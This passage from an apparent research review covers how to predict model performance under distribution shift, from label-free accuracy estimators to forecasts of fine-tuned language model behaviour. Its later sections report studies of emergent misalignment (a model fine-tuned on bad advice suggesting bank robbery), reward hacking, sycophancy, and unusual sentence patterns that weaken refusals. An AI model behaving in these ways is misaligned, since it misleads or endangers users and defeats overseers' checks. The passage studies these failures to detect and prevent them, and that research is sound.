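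The 0.93 correlation overstates how well the method ranks similar models. Classifiers trained on one manufacturer's images did worse on the second manufacturer's images, while those trained on the second's did better on the first's, and separating these two groups is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for sharpness. On mammograms, the generated images predicted the right direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the drop. The generator was trained on images from the target scanners, so a hospital could use this method if it had scans from the new scanner without diagnoses, but not for a scanner that nobody had used yet.

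There is some evidence that training on generated shifts improves results on natural ones. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal parts generated and real images did better on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet. The same study found that the ranking of models can change with the strength of the shift, so testing at one strength isn't enough. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a network can easily tell generated pictures of bears and big cats from real ones. Errors on the generated pictures roughly predicted the size of the errors on real ones, but they couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only on real pictures.

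Training on a test's own format is riskier, because the model may learn the format. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, trained an image network to give a pasted bird the same internal representation on any background. Their full method scored above 90% on the worst group of Waterbirds even when every training image had a matching background, and they report that it also worked on real photographs. A simpler version, which pulled each class towards an arbitrary target, reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on pasted images but only 11.7% on real ones, so it would have looked robust if tested only on pasted images.

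A test can also lose its value without anyone training on it deliberately. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections gathered from the web already contain blur, compression and the other kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C. A high score on that test may therefore show only that a model has trained on similar pictures. They made six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The standard deviation of scores across nine models was about 27 points on these distortions, compared with about 10 on other common shifted datasets. But cameras rarely produce images like these mosaics, so the new test resembles deployment less than the old one.

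A small set of real photographs is a useful check on a constructed test. The waterbird developer could collect 100 photographs of birds in the wrong surroundings and keep them out of training. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 4 points, which is too large to separate two similar runs but small enough to expose a model like Zaazou and Thomas's simpler version.

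## Can accuracy in deployment be estimated without labels?

Accuracy in deployment can often be estimated without labels to within a few percentage points when the deployment data are blurred, restyled or re-collected versions of the training data. The estimates are much less reliable for groups where a spurious correlation misleads the model, because the model can be confident in its wrong answers.

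The developer starts with a trained model, labelled ID data for validation, and unlabelled data from deployment, such as a hospital's thousands of scans without diagnoses. The simplest forecast ignores the unlabelled data and assumes that accuracy on held-out ID data will carry over. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested this forecast on 12 ImageNet networks and found that it was too high by an average of 23 percentage points on natural shifts and 33 on artificially damaged photographs.

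### Using the model's confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence in an example is the largest of these. If a model is perfectly calibrated, it is right on 80% of the examples to which it gives 80% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Most networks are overconfident, which makes average confidence too optimistic. Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences, which corrects for this by assuming that the model is equally overconfident in both places:

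estimated accuracy = ID accuracy − (average ID confidence − average deployment confidence)

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on validation data, and its average confidence falls to 80% in deployment. Average confidence alone estimates deployment accuracy at 80%, while the difference of confidences estimates it at 75%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses a single cut-off:

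1. Calculate the model's confidence in every validation example.
2. Choose the threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's validation accuracy.
3. Calculate the share of deployment examples above the same threshold. This share is the estimated accuracy.

If a model scores 90% on 1,000 validation examples, the threshold is set so that 900 of them lie above it. If 700 of 1,000 deployment examples lie above it, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

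The threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some examples above it will be wrong and some below it will be right, and the estimate is correct if these two kinds of exception are equally common:

estimate − true accuracy = share of errors above the threshold − share of right answers below it

The next table shows two invented deployments for the same model.

| | Validation | Deployment A | Deployment B |
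|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, right | 860 | 640 | 250 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 40 | 60 | 450 |
| Below the threshold, right | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Below the threshold, wrong | 60 | 240 | 250 |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 70% | 30% |

Deployment B might consist of waterbirds on land, most of which the model confidently classifies as landbirds. The accuracy estimate would then be 40 points too high. Without labels, the developer can't tell the two deployments apart, because each has 700 examples above the threshold.

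On many real shifts the errors roughly balance. Garg and colleagues compared estimated and true accuracy after rescaling each model's probabilities to match its accuracy on validation data. These are the average errors in the estimates, in percentage points. The version of ATC shown uses entropy instead of the largest probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes.

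| Deployment data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, re-collected or sketched | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the broad classes stay the same but the kinds within them are new, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC was still the best of the three, but its average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most deployment decisions.

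Labelled data from other shifts can help. Guillory and colleagues used artificially damaged images to fit a regression from the difference of confidences to the loss of accuracy, which reduced prediction error on natural shifts by 46% compared with other approaches. Such a regression may not transfer to a different sort of shift, though. Garg and colleagues fitted one on familiar kinds of living things and applied it to new kinds. The average prediction error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC reached 10.2 without a regression.

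### Why no method works on every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that accuracy in deployment can't be estimated from unlabelled data without some assumption about the shift. Even a developer who knows everything about the ID data and has unlimited deployment inputs can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions leave a single possible relation between input and label in deployment.

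The proof supposes that two different relations fit everything the developer knows. Wherever they differ, a classifier could give an answer that is less likely under the first relation than under the second. It would then make more errors if the first relation were true. But the inputs and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and is wrong about at least one.

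A hospital example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the patients in the training data are sick, and a shadow appears on 90% of the sick patients' scans and 30% of the healthy ones'. A model that treats every shadow as disease is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 84% of scans have a shadow, which has at least two explanations:

- A shadow means the same as before, so 75% of patients with one are sick, as are 12.5% of the others. The model's accuracy is then 77%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because only the frequency of the inputs has changed.
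- The disease looks the same as before, but 90% of the patients have it. The model's accuracy is then 88%. This is label shift, because only the frequency of the labels has changed.

A developer who knows which explanation is right can calculate the accuracy by reweighting the ID examples. But the scans alone are consistent with both explanations, and with a third in which a new scanner puts shadows on healthy patients' scans and accuracy is even lower.

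### When the threshold survives a broken correlation

Garg and colleagues found that ATC can correctly estimate accuracy when a spurious correlation breaks. They used the kind of easy task that Nagarajan and colleagues had studied, in which a linear classifier relies on one core feature and one spurious feature.

Suppose the core feature's strength is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, and the spurious feature adds 0.5 to the model's score when it matches the label and subtracts 0.5 when it doesn't. Matching examples score at least 0.6, so the model gets them all right with high confidence. It gets mismatched examples wrong when the core feature is weaker than 0.5, which is 40% of them. ATC sets the threshold at a distance of 0.2 from a score of zero, so the mismatched examples with a core feature between 0.3 and 0.7, also 40%, fall below it. If the share of mismatched examples rises from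 5% to 50%, the true accuracy and ATC's estimate both fall from 98% to 80%.

This works because nothing changes within the mismatched group. Garg and colleagues show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the core feature's range shrinks in deployment, for instance if there are no longer any large, clear birds. With the same numbers, the results for mismatched examples are:

| Strength of the core feature in deployment | True accuracy | ATC's estimate |
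|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.1, as in training | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the spurious feature outweighs the core feature so clearly that the model is wrong and confident every time.

Unlike the toy task, real tasks also have errors among matching examples. ATC sets its threshold so that errors above it and right answers below it are equal in number over the whole validation set, but they may not be equal within each group. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 validation examples match and 50 don't. The model makes 10 errors on the matching examples, all below the threshold, along with 15 right answers. It makes 20 errors on the mismatched examples, but only 5 of those 50 examples are below the threshold. In total, there are 30 errors and 30 examples below the threshold, so the threshold is correct for the validation set. If deployment differs only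 in that every example is mismatched, ATC estimates 90% accuracy when the true figure is 60%.

### Comparing several models

Agreement on the line uses predictions from a set of models. The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, so measuring it takes no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that when ID and OOD accuracy lie near one line across neural networks, ID and OOD agreement do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. This gives a way to estimate accuracy:

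1. Collect several networks trained for the task, or several saved versions of one network.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the validation data and on the deployment data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Use the line to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its deployment accuracy.

For satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, so a network with 60% ID accuracy would get an estimate of 54.8%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 53.1%. The two lines matched less closely for CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of a standard photograph test set. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

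A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the deployment data. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.3 points on satellite images, compared with 1.5 for ATC. The average error was 5.5 points on Camelyon17, which has tumour slides from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 11.9 for ATC. On camera-trap pictures it was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for ATC, though estimating accuracy from average confidence did slightly better there, at 4.5.

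The main advantage of this method is that a developer can check without labels whether to distrust the estimate. If the agreements don't lie near a line, the accuracies probably don't either. The agreement line had an R² of 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on the camera traps, compared with 0.995 on satellite images. The method is limited to neural networks, since the slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

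Both the estimate and the warning can fail when models share a shortcut. If every network in the set relies on colour in Colored MNIST, pairs of networks will agree about as often after the colours reverse as before. The accuracy estimated from the agreement line would not drop, although actual accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

### ODP-Bench

In ODP-Bench, the broadest current comparison, Yu and colleagues applied 10 methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. They scored the methods by rank correlation, so a method with a high score can help choose a model, but its accuracy estimates may still be wrong.

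For three datasets with strong spurious correlations, the test set contains only the group on which models usually do worst. These groups are 642 waterbirds on land, 180 blond men from CelebA, and 661 X-rays of sick women from CheXpert.

| Test data | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement on the line | Average of all 10 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificially damaged | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 0.746 |
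| NICO++, new surroundings | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 | 0.705 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 0.185 |
| Waterbirds | 0.219 | 0.825 | 0.473 | 0.059 |
| CelebA | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 | 0.042 |
| CheXpert | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | −0.248 |

The averages include one method, meta-distribution energy, whose scores move in the opposite direction from accuracy on 23 of the 29 datasets. A developer who knew this could reverse the scores, but they count as failures in the averages. Leaving this method out raises the average for damaged CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.746 to 0.921. It hardly changes the average for Waterbirds (0.061) or CelebA (0.085), and it lowers the average for CheXpert to −0.335.

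Two other methods, based on optimal transport, compare the model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the validation data. They assume that this mix changes little, but a worst-group test set contains only one label. Their correlations on the three datasets lie between −0.79 and −0.96. Without these two methods and the energy method, the average correlation is 0.34 for Waterbirds, 0.36 for CelebA and −0.20 for CheXpert, compared with 0.90 for damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. The remaining methods therefore do better on the three datasets than the published averages suggest, but still much worse than on the damaged photographs.

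Each of these three datasets has only 30 models, so a method with no predictive value would often score as high as 0.2 or as low as −0.2 by chance. The difference of confidences scored −0.752 on CheXpert, which chance can't easily explain, and 0.825 on Waterbirds, so a developer with a new dataset would not know whether to follow the method's ranking or reverse it.

### What the failures have in common

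Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident about certain groups. In CelebA, a model learns the strong link between blond hair and women, and then classifies blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same problem in active learning, where a developer labels the examples a model is least certain about. If the model has learned a spurious correlation, its uncertainty reflects that correlation too, so the method skips examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

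Overconfidence could also explain the negative scores. A model that relies more on the link between hair and sex will be more confident about blond men and less accurate on them. Ranking models by confidence would then put the least accurate first.

To test the role of spurious correlations, Yu and colleagues used PACS, a dataset of objects in four artistic styles. They treated each of its seven categories as a separate test set, which gives subsets without a strong spurious correlation. They ran the five methods that can work with a single label, including ATC, the difference of confidences and agreement on the line. The methods' average rank correlation was between 0.637 and 0.786 in every category, compared with 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert.

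This control shows that these methods can work on a test set with only one label. Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures, but PACS differs from the failing datasets in other ways. It has seven classes instead of two, its shift is in style, and its categories, unlike waterbirds on land, are not rare in training. A group's rarity could make predictions harder even without a misleading background. A stronger control would be to train models on Waterbirds with the correlation removed and waterbirds on land kept equally rare, then test them on the same 642 images.

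The results on NICO++ are also consistent with the explanation. Its test photographs show objects in surroundings absent from training, yet all ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7, ignoring the energy method's sign. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a shift that mostly changes which images occur and barely changes the relation between image and label. A change of background alone therefore does not necessarily make these methods fail.

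### Bringing in an outside model

Every method so far depends on models trained on the same data, so one remedy is to add a model trained on different data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, which was trained on a large set of captioned images. Its method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's probabilities to be comparable with those of the model under test and averages the two, giving more weight to the more confident model. It then measures how well the tested model's prediction matches this average and estimates accuracy with a threshold, as ATC does.

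Suppose the tested model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird in a forest. The match is 0.81 if CLIP gives "landbird" 0.7, but only 0.66 if CLIP gives "waterbird" 0.7. The lower match may be low enough for the method to count the answer as an error. CLIP can therefore help catch a confident mistake, but the tested model still gets more than half of the weight because it is more confident. CLIP may also have learned to associate forests with landbirds from its own training images.

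The improvement so far is small. FRAP's average error was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method, and FRAP's error rose to 7.32 when Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP. They assume covariate shift, and their ten source datasets don't include Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert, so the results don't show whether an outside model fixes the failures in ODP-Bench.

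*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate evaluator on statistics of how a model behaves on its training data and on the unlabelled data, aiming to estimate performance with an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Garg and colleagues' proof applies here too, so a hospital could rely on the interval only if its own shift resembled the ones the evaluator was trained on.

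### How many labels an estimate is worth

A random sample of n labelled deployment examples estimates accuracy p with an average error of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), whatever the shift. Forty labels bring this below FRAP's average error of 6.53 points at any accuracy. Matching the 1.3-point error of agreement on the line for satellite images would take about 940 labels at an accuracy of 50%. The label-free method can therefore save many labels on shifts where it works, and a developer who is unsure whether it works can check with a few dozen labels.

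The check has to cover the groups that matter. Fewer than 1% of CelebA's training images show blond men, so forty random photographs from the same source would probably include none. The developer would have to look for such images, which requires already suspecting that the model does poorly on this group.

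## Can training data predict how a fine-tuned language model will behave?

Training data can often predict which of two correlated features a fine-tuned language model will use, and sometimes roughly which traits will change. The better forecasts also use the model itself, because the same examples can affect two models differently. Researchers have no dependable way to predict how often a fine-tuned model will misbehave.

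Fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model, takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Developers can't count the correlations in a pre-training collection as they can count waterbirds on water, because the collection can contain trillions of words and nobody has labelled its features. Yet pre-training data still affect a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a toy experiment that varied the amount of unwanted behaviour in the pre-training data. When there was more of it, fine-tuning the models to misbehave on one hard task spread the misbehaviour more widely to other subjects, relative to its effect on the task itself. For an easy task, the pre-training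 mix made little difference.

Language models can also fail in more ways than image classifiers, which can only choose the wrong label. A language model can flatter its user or give dangerous advice, and it may do so on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

### An early case: CoinRun

Correlations in training can affect what a system pursues as well as how it labels things. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids monsters and obstacles and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal.

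The agent's score partly hides this, because the coin is often on the way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere, so training did not need to cover every position.

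The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other games. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner, then let it appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept using the location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned colour more than shape, although both had been equally reliable in training.

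### Feature strength

Features of text compete in the same way. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories. One category contained only Spanish passages with code and the other only English prose, so the model could learn to sort by either language or type of text. When the researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

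They measured how firmly it did so with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds the model gives one label over the other. Suppose the model favours the label indicated by language by 8 on Spanish prose and by 6 on English code. The average, 7, is the margin by which the model favours language over code, and it corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1. A negative margin would mean that the model followed code.

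The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including capital letters, formal tone, medical subject matter and lying. They then looked for a single number for each feature, its feature strength, that would reproduce the margins:

margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

If language has a strength of 9 and code a strength of 2, the expected margin is 7. Chess ratings work similarly. Lovering and colleagues, by contrast, measure the extractability of each feature separately.

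When each pair was left out in turn, strengths calculated from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature would win in 92.4% of cases. Both features in the left-out pair had appeared in many other pairs, though, so a developer with an untested feature would first have to run some contests with it. Strength can also be estimated with less computation from the model before fine-tuning. How far a feature shifts that model's activations just before the model answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the feature's strength.

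Lying, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. If a developer trains a lie detector on data where the lies are also in formal language, the detector may therefore learn to detect formality instead.

The strengths were less useful when two features were nearly equally strong. In about 40% of those runs, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage, and retraining sometimes changed which feature it learned. For a few pairs, the feature it learned depended on how the researchers had combined them. For example, the model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers swapped the moods. They were about 80% sure of the overall findings, partly because an AI system had run most of the experiments.

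### Sentence patterns

Few developers would think of checking sentence structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn to link a topic with the grammatical pattern of the sentences about it. The paper defines a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun.

They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements that connect two names, such as a place and its country. Each kind of fact always appeared in its own pattern, with neutral wording that gave no other clue to the subject. They then asked for the facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact. Each cell of the table gives accuracy with the usual pattern, then with the borrowed one.

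| Wording of the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Using a sentence pattern from another subject lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points with the training wording, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. The antonym results are more worrying. With the subject's usual pattern, the models still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time after an antonym reversed or destroyed the question's meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" Pattern and subject were perfectly correlated in these data, so the experiment shows that models can learn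 the link, but not how often they learn it from ordinary training data.

Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a set of instructions built from fixed templates. OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of short texts from prompts that contained synonyms, and scored 85% on templates that the researchers counted as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. These gaps are weaker evidence because the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. The model had already failed on the other templates, so some gap would appear even without a link between sentence pattern and subject. The researchers also found that an unusual sentence pattern can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

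### Misconduct on subjects the data never mention

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a failure, called emergent misalignment, that would be even harder to spot in the training data. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this and got the same effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same training questions had no such effect.

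The share of bad examples in a training set is a poor predictor of misalignment. With 6,000 examples in each set, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but it took 75% with insecure code. Filtering out harmful text isn't enough to prevent it either. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with answers that expressed popular ones.

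Even among plainly harmful training examples, some affect a model's behavior much more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% they estimated to be most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted little about its influence.

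The influence scores compare the change each example makes to the model's weights with the change that would produce more bad answers. This requires a model that has already gone wrong, so the method can help clean a dataset after a failed run but can't predict the first failure. Scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found an earlier sign of misalignment inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into separate features, and found one that is active on speech by morally dubious characters. This "toxic persona" feature was more active after fine-tuning even when only 5% of the examples were bad, although tests of the model's answers found no misalignment. A developer could use the feature to catch a problem before it shows in the answers, but only after fine-tuning the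 model.

### Forecasts from the model before fine-tuning

A model's activations can also supply a forecast before any fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors (2025) are one way to do this. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind.
2. Subtract the average activations. The difference is a direction, v, that represents the trait.
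3. Measure how far the training text points along that direction, which is (h · v)/‖v‖ for text with average activation h.
4. Compare this with how much the trait changes after fine-tuning.

Suppose activations had only two values and v were (3, 4), which has length 5. Text with an average activation of (2, 1) would score (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and text with (−1, 2) would score 1. The forecast is that the first text will strengthen the trait more.

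Someone has to choose the trait first, and the direction may not suit every dataset. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a related kind of direction, extracted from models after fine-tuning. In OLMo models, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (average cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means the same direction), but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

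Li and colleagues' own forecast requires no named trait. They passed the training prompts and 822 new prompts through the original model and calculated

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the new prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

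The reported correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, and probably calculated the correlation over these averages. Averaging removes most of the noise, so a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts could become −0.73 across groups. Li and colleagues also reported the layer of the network that gave the strongest correlation, although many other layers worked too. Another language model assigned the scores, and its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ones.

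Distance also hardly predicted the effect of small changes in a prompt's wording. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a prompt, the harmfulness of the answers changed a lot, but the correlations with distance were only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did better (0.53 to 0.75), but a developer would have to fine-tune the model to get those scores.

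Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions, but they used the fine-tuned model's scores to fit the relation. Lower loss on the narrow training data also usually went with more misalignment, so a forecast that ignores how long the developer trains will miss part of the effect.

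In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate fine-tuning without training the model. They averaged the activations of the training examples, multiplied the average by a factor α, and added the result to the original model's activations while it answered test questions. The training data looked unrelated to the preferences it produced, and neither a keyword search nor screening by GPT-4o found anything. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

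| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The one for Reagan was in the right direction but 76 points too low, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and kept the best result. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, a developer couldn't choose α this way before training. A forecast took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so the method may be useful as a warning, but a forecast of no change wouldn't be very reassuring.

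### The wording of training prompts

A forecast based only on the answers in a training set will sometimes be wrong, because the prompts also affect what the model learns. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training question and left the answers unchanged. Without the instruction, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

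They call this inoculation prompting. They think training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts also greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes or examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored. The models still learned each narrow behaviour. But some instructions, including one that merely described the model as a writer of insecure code, could still bring out broad misconduct afterwards, which a test without such instructions would miss.

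In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an ordinary spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one, then tested it on reviews with the relation reversed. Training with their best instruction, to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation.

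An instruction's effect on the original model also predicted how well it would work in training. The more strongly it brought out the unwanted behaviour, the better it prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and cheating on code. The prediction failed for a Qwen 2 model without instruction training, because no instruction made it cheat before fine-tuning. Small changes in wording also mattered, as replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

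### Traits that rewards carry along

In reinforcement learning, a developer has no fixed set of answers to inspect, because the model writes them during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits change in this case with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can read off an answer, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

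Here s is an answer's trait score, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose that 40% of answers follow a hint from the user and that one step makes those answers 10% more likely. The covariance of ω and s is 0.04, so 44% of answers follow the hint after the step. This can happen even if the reward has no term for hints, as long as the answers that follow them tend to earn higher rewards.

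To test this, the researchers gave a small Qwen model four-option arithmetic questions with a suggested answer and rewarded only correct answers. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The equation tracked this change closely, but it uses the model's probabilities before and after each step, so it can monitor training but not forecast it. A developer could still have spotted the risk before training by checking how often the suggestions were right, because following a suggestion that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing among four options.

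### Which forecasts do best

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared several forecasts of how strengthening one trait changes others. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, one at a time in three models by fine-tuning on 50 examples. They then measured the change in every other trait, which they call spillover. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured spillover.

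| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The reverse experiment (strengthen B and measure A) | 0.18 |

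The most accurate forecast came from running the same training on other models. A developer could do this with a cheaper model first, although three models are too few to show how well it works in general. Forecasting with a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, costs almost nothing and was more accurate than any forecast based on reasoning about the traits. When Hunter and colleagues asked models whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same after fine-tuning, the models' answers were right 60% of the time.

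Some of the errors involve traits that a developer might well train on purpose. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the human correlations predicted the opposite. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of the spillover that the forecasts missed may come from the random seed, as did the differences among McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT.

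## How well have tests before release predicted performance in real use?

Tests before release have often predicted which model would do better in real use, or whether a problem would become more common. They have been less reliable at predicting how well a model would perform. One sepsis alert had an AUC of roughly 0.8 in its developer's figures but 0.63 at an outside hospital, while a pneumonia detector's AUC fell by only about 0.01 on a second group of patients.

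Most of the medical evidence comes from running a model on another hospital's past records. This is closer to real use than testing on held-out data, but no doctor acts on the results, so it can't show how the model affects care.

### X-rays from another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions. They trained a network on pooled X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

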